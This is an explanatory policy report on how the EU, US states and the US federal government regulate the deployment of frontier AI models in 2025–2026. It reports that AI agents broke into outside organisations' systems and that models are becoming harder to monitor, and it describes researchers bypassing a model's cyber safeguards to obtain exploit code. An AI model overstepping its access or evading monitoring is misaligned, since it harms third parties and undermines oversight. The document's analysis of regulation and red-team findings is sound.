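A Model Report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It contains all the test results relevant to understanding the risks, along with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. It also describes how the company has used the model, including to build other models, and what it plans to do with it over the next six months. If no independent evaluator took part in the testing, the company must justify that.

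The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the company places the model on the market. Like the Californian rule, this lets a company submit it on the day the model is released, so officials may first see the report too late to influence the launch.

The company may also send the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it promptly sends an interim report. For a model that goes on the market on 1 October, the full report could arrive as late as 22 October. The interim report must give the company's reasons for going ahead and any information about important changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique, but the detailed test results can wait for the full report. The company must still finish the assessment before launch.

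Companies share most of this only with the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards if published.

### Monitoring and updates after launch

After launch, signatories have to look for signs that the risks are greater than they thought. They can collect reports from users, pay people who find flaws or watch public forums for misuse. They also have to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They don't have to do this for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't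 delay the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reason to think that its safety case no longer holds, for example after a serious incident, the discovery of a better way to test the model or the addition of powerful tools. The Code requires the update within a "reasonable" time. If the company is making a change to the model that requires an update, it must finish a new full assessment and the updated report before it offers the new version. A developer that puts a much stronger model behind the same chatbot therefore faces a clearer rule in the EU than in China.

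A signatory must send an updated report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, if the signatory will launch a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe. Companies now release models so often that many will probably replace a model before its first update is due.

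Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

These deadlines are for the first report. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The deadlines apply to incidents at any point in the model's life, including training and testing.

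### What has applied since 2025 and what the AI Office can enforce

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Companies that were already training or planning a systemic-risk model on that day had two weeks to notify. Developers whose models were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply fully.

During the first year, the Commission could designate models and decide contested classifications, but it could not fine anyone. The AI Office instead held technical discussions with developers about their risk assessments, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. These discussions remain its preferred tool.

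On 2 August 2026 the Office gained the power to demand information, test models itself and order a company to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission does not approve models before launch, but it can restrict, withdraw or recall them afterwards.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the Act, changed none of these dates. It delayed rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. While lawmakers were still negotiating, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that these delays did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no change to the notification rules in Article 52, and enforcement began on 2 August as planned.

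According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

The Office has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in the summer of 2026, in which their AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations. It did so after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The OpenAI case became public only days before the Office gained its new powers. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson told companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).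 Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

In November the Commission asked the two companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also covers an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to follow up these requests with its stronger powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

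The letter also criticizes the whole system for basing its most demanding duties on what developers declare about themselves. For example, each developer estimates its own compute using a method it chooses, and the Office would find it hard to discover a large training run that nobody had reported. The signatories want the EU to be able to check compute use and test results independently.

That would take more staff than the Office has. In July 2026 it had 145 people, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team, according to Soares. The Commission has proposed another 38 enforcement posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

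## What must be published by deployment day under US state law?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require a developer to have a report on its website by the day it first lets outsiders use the model. No official has to read the report first. This is the laws' main deadline. In the European Union, a developer may have to notify the regulator much earlier, before training starts.

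California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though some Illinois duties start a year later. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

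### What the report has to contain

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a *transparency report* before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. AGORA's copy of the statute lists seven items that every report must include: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items covers dangers or test results, and a developer could take most of them from its product page.

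Large developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year together with their affiliates, must add summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- other steps they took to follow their own safety framework

*Catastrophic risk* here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The risk that a model will give thousands of people bad medical advice would fall outside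 this definition.

The extra duties depend on the previous year's revenue, so a company with billions from investors but few sales could train one of the world's most capable models and publish only the seven basic items. SB 53's civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so smaller ones have less to fear from leaving something out.

Unlike the Chinese standard, SB 53 does not list required tests or set pass rates. A large developer summarises the assessments it carried out under its own safety framework, so the framework largely determines what it reports. The developer can include this information in a longer document, such as the "system card" that many companies already publish with a new model. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security if it explains the redactions where possible and keeps the full version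 for five years.

A large developer must also comply with its own framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose a company's framework rules out releasing a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until its safeguards have passed a certain test. Releasing the model before then would break state law. This is the closest California comes to a barrier before release, but the company writes the condition and can change it. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so on a literal reading it could loosen the condition, release the model the next day and publish the change and its reasons a few weeks later.

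The developer also has some discretion over when an update needs a new report. The statute does not define "substantially modified", but it requires the framework to describe how the developer decides whether a change is substantial.

### Does a limited release count?

A limited release to customers normally triggers the duty to publish, because under SB 53 a developer deploys a model by making it "available to a third party" to use, change or copy. The definition sets no minimum number of users and does not require a sale or an offer to the public. If a developer lets one bank use a new model to look for flaws in the bank's software, it has probably deployed the model and must publish its report by the time the bank gets access.

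The exception is access for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A security firm that the developer hires to attack the model clearly fits, as does a government laboratory that tests it for dangerous capabilities.

Many early-access programmes fall in between. A software company might get the model free for two months, use it in its daily work and send the developer a list of complaints. The developer would call this evaluation, but the company might say it was simply using the model. The statute does not specify whose purpose matters, or how to weigh one purpose against another. It also does not define "third party", so it is unclear whether giving the model to a sister company counts.

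These uncertainties could greatly help a developer that wants to keep a new model secret. The report must appear on a public website, so a company that deploys a model to a few customers normally has to reveal that the model exists. The power to redact parts of a report would be a weak basis for publishing nothing. But if giving those customers access counts as evaluation rather than deployment, the company can wait to publish.

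The developer does not have to publish a new report when it releases the model to the general public, unless it has substantially modified the model since the first deployment. A report published for the first partners in August can therefore cover a launch in October, even if testing in between has shown the model to be more dangerous than the report indicates. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies and might force the company to correct the report, but SB 53 sets no deadline for the correction.

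### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's rule almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, has the same deadline, required contents and definition of deployment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds "researching" to the exempt purposes, so giving a model to university researchers in Illinois would be less likely to count as deployment. It also requires the risk summaries to be in a machine-readable format.

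| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the transparency report | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment |
| Report duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework for large developers | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Annual independent audit | None | None | From 1 January 2028 |
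| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In Illinois, the duty to publish transparency reports begins on 1 January 2027. Section 99 brings the whole Act into force on that date, and only the framework and the audit have a later date of their own. Incident reports and the regular summaries on internal use therefore also begin in 2027. Law firms describe these dates differently. Wilson Sonsini puts most provisions in 2027, which matches the Act's text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2027 for the state disclosure requirement and whistleblower protections, and 2028 for the framework and the audit, but could easily leave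 readers unsure about the transparency report.

During 2027, a large developer in Illinois must summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework, even though the state does not yet require it to have a framework. A company could argue that it therefore has nothing to summarise. It would gain little from this argument, because California and New York will both require a framework that year and the company will probably publish one report for all three states.

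Lawyers also disagree about whether the three laws are becoming a single standard. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging "patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard. "National standard" is the more accurate description of the report due at deployment, since one document can satisfy all three states. The laws differ mostly in what happens afterwards. Those differences may grow, because a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules and may consider further reporting and publication requirements.

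In New York and Illinois, large developers also may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The company also pays a share of the cost of running the scheme. The rule is much less strict than its wording suggests, because the state does not review the model or approve the statement. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is very little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

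### What the Illinois audit checks

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies.

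The auditor checks whether the company substantially complied with its duties on the framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. It describes any material departures and the reasons for them, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. It can therefore compare the summary published on deployment day with the full test results. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to test the model or judge whether the company should have released it.

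A company also does not have to wait for the audit before releasing a model, and the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. If a company deployed a model in February 2028, hired its auditor that November and received the audit report the following March, it would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Readers might first learn in April 2029 that the company had skipped a promised test, and by then it would probably have replaced the model. The company must also send the report to state officials within the same 30 days, but their copy is redacted too.

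An audit can still influence earlier decisions, because a company that expects one has a reason to keep better records and follow its framework. Similarly, a financial audit may discourage fraud, but it does not stop a company from making a bad investment.

### The duties California rejected in 2024

California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and it imposed duties at two points before a model reached the public.

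Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely and adopt a written safety and security protocol. Before releasing the finished model, or using it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or help cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it beyond those three purposes.

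A company might start training a model in January, let its staff write software with it in June, and give it to partner firms in August. That company would have needed the shutdown mechanism in January and the assessment in June. Under SB 53, its transparency report is due in August.

Unlike a publication rule, SB 1047 would have made some releases unlawful, but it would not have required a state official to approve the model. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and the Attorney General could have sued if that judgment was unreasonable. The bill would also have required annual independent audits, an idea that Illinois later revived.

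Some of the bill's other duties did not depend on a release. An early draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have required developers to report safety incidents to a new Frontier Model Division. The final version had them report to the Attorney General instead. Both versions would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check the plans of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

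Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in a California Assembly committee analysis, he accepted that the consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable, but refused to settle for "a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He also objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security.

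The objection about size is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, and according to its opening findings, smaller models may need legislation later. But it covers dangerous small models no more than SB 1047 would have. SB 53 differs more from SB 1047 in what it requires of the companies it covers.

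The lack of evidence had more influence on the new law. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues based its principles on "trust but verify", meaning that the state would rely on companies' knowledge of their own models but find ways to check what they said. The report emphasised transparency, and a month later Wiener rewrote SB 53 to include its findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A later analysis by the California Assembly called the result "very light-touch". Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto.

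*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a review of the law's first year, explains the reasoning behind it: legislators who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first. Company reports are supposed to provide some of that evidence. The review also calls SB 53 a first step and notes that many governments will want to know that a model has been properly tested for safety before they allow it to be deployed.

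Another argument for disclosure was that the large developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the state could make the practice compulsory and more consistent without burdening them much. The weakness is that a company can comply with the publication rule by honestly reporting a grave risk, then release the model anyway, unless its own framework or another law prevents that. In SB 53's findings, the legislature states that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the operative sections do not impose a general duty of care.

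### The deployment ban that New York removed

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had settled on disclosure. It would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Before deployment, the developer would also have had to write a safety protocol, keep records of its tests and put appropriate safeguards in place. As with SB 1047, the developer would have decided whether to deploy, and the Attorney General could have challenged that decision in court.

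The ban would have required a company to hold back a model if its tests showed an extreme risk that it could not reduce. If the company released the model anyway, the test records could have been used as evidence against it. But developers and courts have no agreed way to decide when such a risk becomes unreasonable. A cautious company might have delayed a fairly safe model, while a more confident company released a more dangerous one and defended its judgment later.

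Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after the legislature had agreed to amendments that, according to Davis Polk, would bring it closer to California's law. Her approval memorandum, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), presents that agreement as the basis for her signature. In announcing the law, Hochul emphasised a common benchmark for the leading technology states while the federal government had failed to act. That is a reason to match California's rule, but it does not show that a deployment ban would have worked badly.

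The amendment repealed and replaced the entire first version, removing the ban and the original test of which companies were covered. That test had included a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The new version uses California's definitions.

Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law, so New York may have had a deployment ban on paper for about a week.

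Illinois did not have to make the same retreat, because its legislators started from the California and New York texts. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that Newsom had offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, he likewise argued that Congress should pass similar legislation but had so far been unwilling, the Daily Herald reported.

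### Has federal law overridden the state rules?

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law that overrides, or *preempts*, these state rules. Federal preemption has been a serious possibility for as long as California's SB 53 has existed, and under its express terms the Act does not apply where federal law preempts it.

The White House has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules could displace a state AI law that conflicts with them.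 Neither measure is a statute, and EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the authority to cancel state laws.

However, federal pressure can change state law without a court ruling. After Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's broader AI Act, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices, before any court had decided the suits.

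Bills in Congress would affect the transparency reports more directly. In June, a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed to preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. Its effect on existing state duties could depend on how courts interpret "new".

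In November Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead, meaning that the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Illinois could then argue that its audit requirement should stay, but somebody would have to decide what counts as more protective. The Democrats take control of the House in January, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

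Senate negotiators have considered a September draft that would override state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If Congress passed something like it, developers would no longer have to follow the state rules, but the federal government could stop them from releasing a model, a power that California and New York both decided against including in their own laws.

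SB 53 also allows the state to accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, but only for safety incidents. New York has a similar provision. Illinois could let a developer meet the whole Act through federal law, if that law also required independent audits. No such federal law exists yet, so the New York and Illinois reporting duties are still due to start on 1 January 2027.

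## Can the US government delay a release without an approval law?

Congress has never required companies to get government approval before launching an AI model. But in June 2026 the US government kept two frontier models from the general public for about two to three weeks each. It forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after launch, and it persuaded OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers first. Ten days before the first intervention, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing such models, under which review was voluntary.

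### Testing by agreement

The government could already test models before release through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025, but its main work has hardly changed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It evaluates frontier models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

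OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the institute access to new models before and after public release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and the government renegotiated the two older ones, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

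CAISI also does joint research with its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that this research led OpenAI and Anthropic to make specific security improvements (NIST, 2025). A test can therefore be useful even if the tester has no power over the launch, because the developer usually wants to fix what the tester finds.

CAISI's testing agreements with AI companies are memoranda of understanding, which give the testers access to a model but no veto over its release. If CAISI found a serious problem the day before a launch, it would have to persuade the company to wait or persuade an official with legal powers to intervene.

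### What the executive order set up

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, added a more formal review focused on cyberattacks. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build the review with other parts of the government.

Their first task was to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. A model that scores above a certain threshold is a *covered frontier model*, and the director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials. Because the benchmark is secret, a company can't work out its model's result itself, as it could with training compute, so it has to ask the government whether the model qualifies. The order lets it ask while the model is still in development. A model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would presumably stay below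 the threshold.

The second task was to create a voluntary framework for covered models. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and can work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The partner stage makes particular sense for cyber risks, because a model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. A bank or a water company that gets the model a few weeks early can repair its systems before criminals have the same tool. In the same order, Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also ordered a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

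Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security noted that an order alone could not lawfully have created one, because the president would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress. But the disclaimer covers only section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

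### When the 30 days end

Accounts differ on what happens at the end of the 30 days. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes them as the period before public release. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model.

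Taft is right. The order puts the review window before the date when developers plan to release their models "to other trusted partners", so the window ends at that limited release. The order does not set a length for the partner stage that follows. If a company had no partner stage, the window would presumably end at the public launch, but the order does not cover that case.

A developer can also offer less than the maximum of thirty days. But the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company could not sue officials who asked for more time.

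An earlier draft had a 90-day window. In early May the White House was considering several kinds of review, and some officials wanted first access to new models without the power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but called off the ceremony because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) links the cancellation to reported calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders.

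It is less certain whether the 90 days would have been compulsory. The Next Web describes a mandatory review with formal powers of evaluation, but IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* treats submission as voluntary in both the draft and the signed order. The draft was probably voluntary, because Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two texts nearly identical, and the signed order contains no compulsory review.

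### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government had tested Fable's safeguards before launch, alongside the company, the UK institute and private testers. Together they spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none of them found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of the model's cyber abilities.

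Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

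Anthropic replied that, in its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had also set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and in its view the Amazon technique had got only those harmless requests past the filters. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its argument about weaker models is a good one, because withdrawing one model does little to stop an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere.

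Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. Legislators asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He would not confirm the report but said the letter was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026).

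The models came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 stayed under the restrictions. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Commerce withdrew the controls that day, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

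Under Commerce's conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The last commitment gave the government some influence over Anthropic's later models, although the order covered only two. Commerce reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

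### GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model to partners approved by the government. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

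OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview of the three GPT-5.6 models, of which Sol is the strongest, to about 20 partners. Officials approved each customer's access, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web (2026). CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Chief executive Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and the company resolved them. The Commerce and Treasury secretaries and the National Cyber Director took part. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI launched the models publicly on 9 July, after the administration had approved the launch.

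By its own standards, OpenAI could have launched GPT‑5.6 Sol earlier. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the model had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not built a complete working attack by itself. This left it below the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI also gave its own reason for a gradual release, which was that benchmarks can't cover every use of a model. But it said that the government had asked for the limited preview, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. It argued that the delay kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

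| Model | First release | Government action | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June, to the public | Licence requirement from 12 to 30 June | 1 July, to the public again |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June, to selected partners | Licence requirement from 12 June, with exemptions from 26 June; withdrawn on 30 June | Selected US organisations from 26 June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June, to about 20 partners | Request to limit the launch | 9 July, to the public |

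Mythos 5 has no date for a full public release because Anthropic never planned one. On 9 July it was still available only to a small group of American organisations.

### Did Commerce have the power?

The request to OpenAI needed no legal basis, because a company is free to agree to a request. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own limits as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. The directive to Anthropic was an order, and lawyers soon questioned it.

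Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that the letter to Anthropic relied on. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

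The main difficulty is that using a model over the internet doesn't look much like an export. When a customer in Canada asks the model a question, its weights stay on the company's servers. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that they don't cover it yet.

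Commerce could argue that access to a model gives away the technology indirectly, because rivals can use the model's answers to copy it through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes this. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If the possibility of recovering source code does not make that an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

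The letter was also unusually broad. The military intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, but Commerce required a licence for foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown found a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, given the models' reported capabilities, but no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

Commerce had a stronger legal case for applying the order to Anthropic's foreign employees, at least those who handle the weights, because giving someone the weights probably does release the technology. Its case was weakest for ordinary customers, who were the reason the order had such a large effect.

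Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 18 June. In the letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to have the restrictions lifted. Kessler later told the House hearing that there had been no interagency review and that Commerce's letters did not require one.

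No court had ruled on these questions before the controls ended. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, and Commerce withdrew it a week later. Just Security had predicted that courts would immediately block a licensing scheme that had no plausible basis in statute. But a developer can lose several weeks of sales before a judge rules, so even an order that would probably fail in court can delay a release.

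But export controls have limits. The directive applied only to foreign nationals, and American users lost access because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users. A company that could verify nationality might be able to keep serving Americans under a similar order. Export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, so they would do little to restrict weights that anyone can download.

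### How voluntary is the review now?

At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could make the next company come forward if the review was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's pathway. By Kessler's account, a company that declines the review risks an export order.

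Critics with quite different politics reached similar conclusions. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had in practice created an involuntary licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later called the framework voluntary "in name only". The Commerce Secretary's wording supports them. When he lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported.

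This is still weaker than an approval rule. No law makes it illegal to launch a model without a review, and the government would have to act against each company separately, on disputed legal grounds. A small developer whose model attracted little attention might never hear from Commerce. But the few companies at the frontier have a lot to lose from a sudden shutdown, so it makes sense for them to get the government's agreement first. China's filing procedure works in much the same way for established companies, except that China publishes the standard developers have to meet.

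Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a statute, through a transparent and fair process. It objected that Commerce had withdrawn a product with hundreds of millions of users over one narrow bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases, because no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak.

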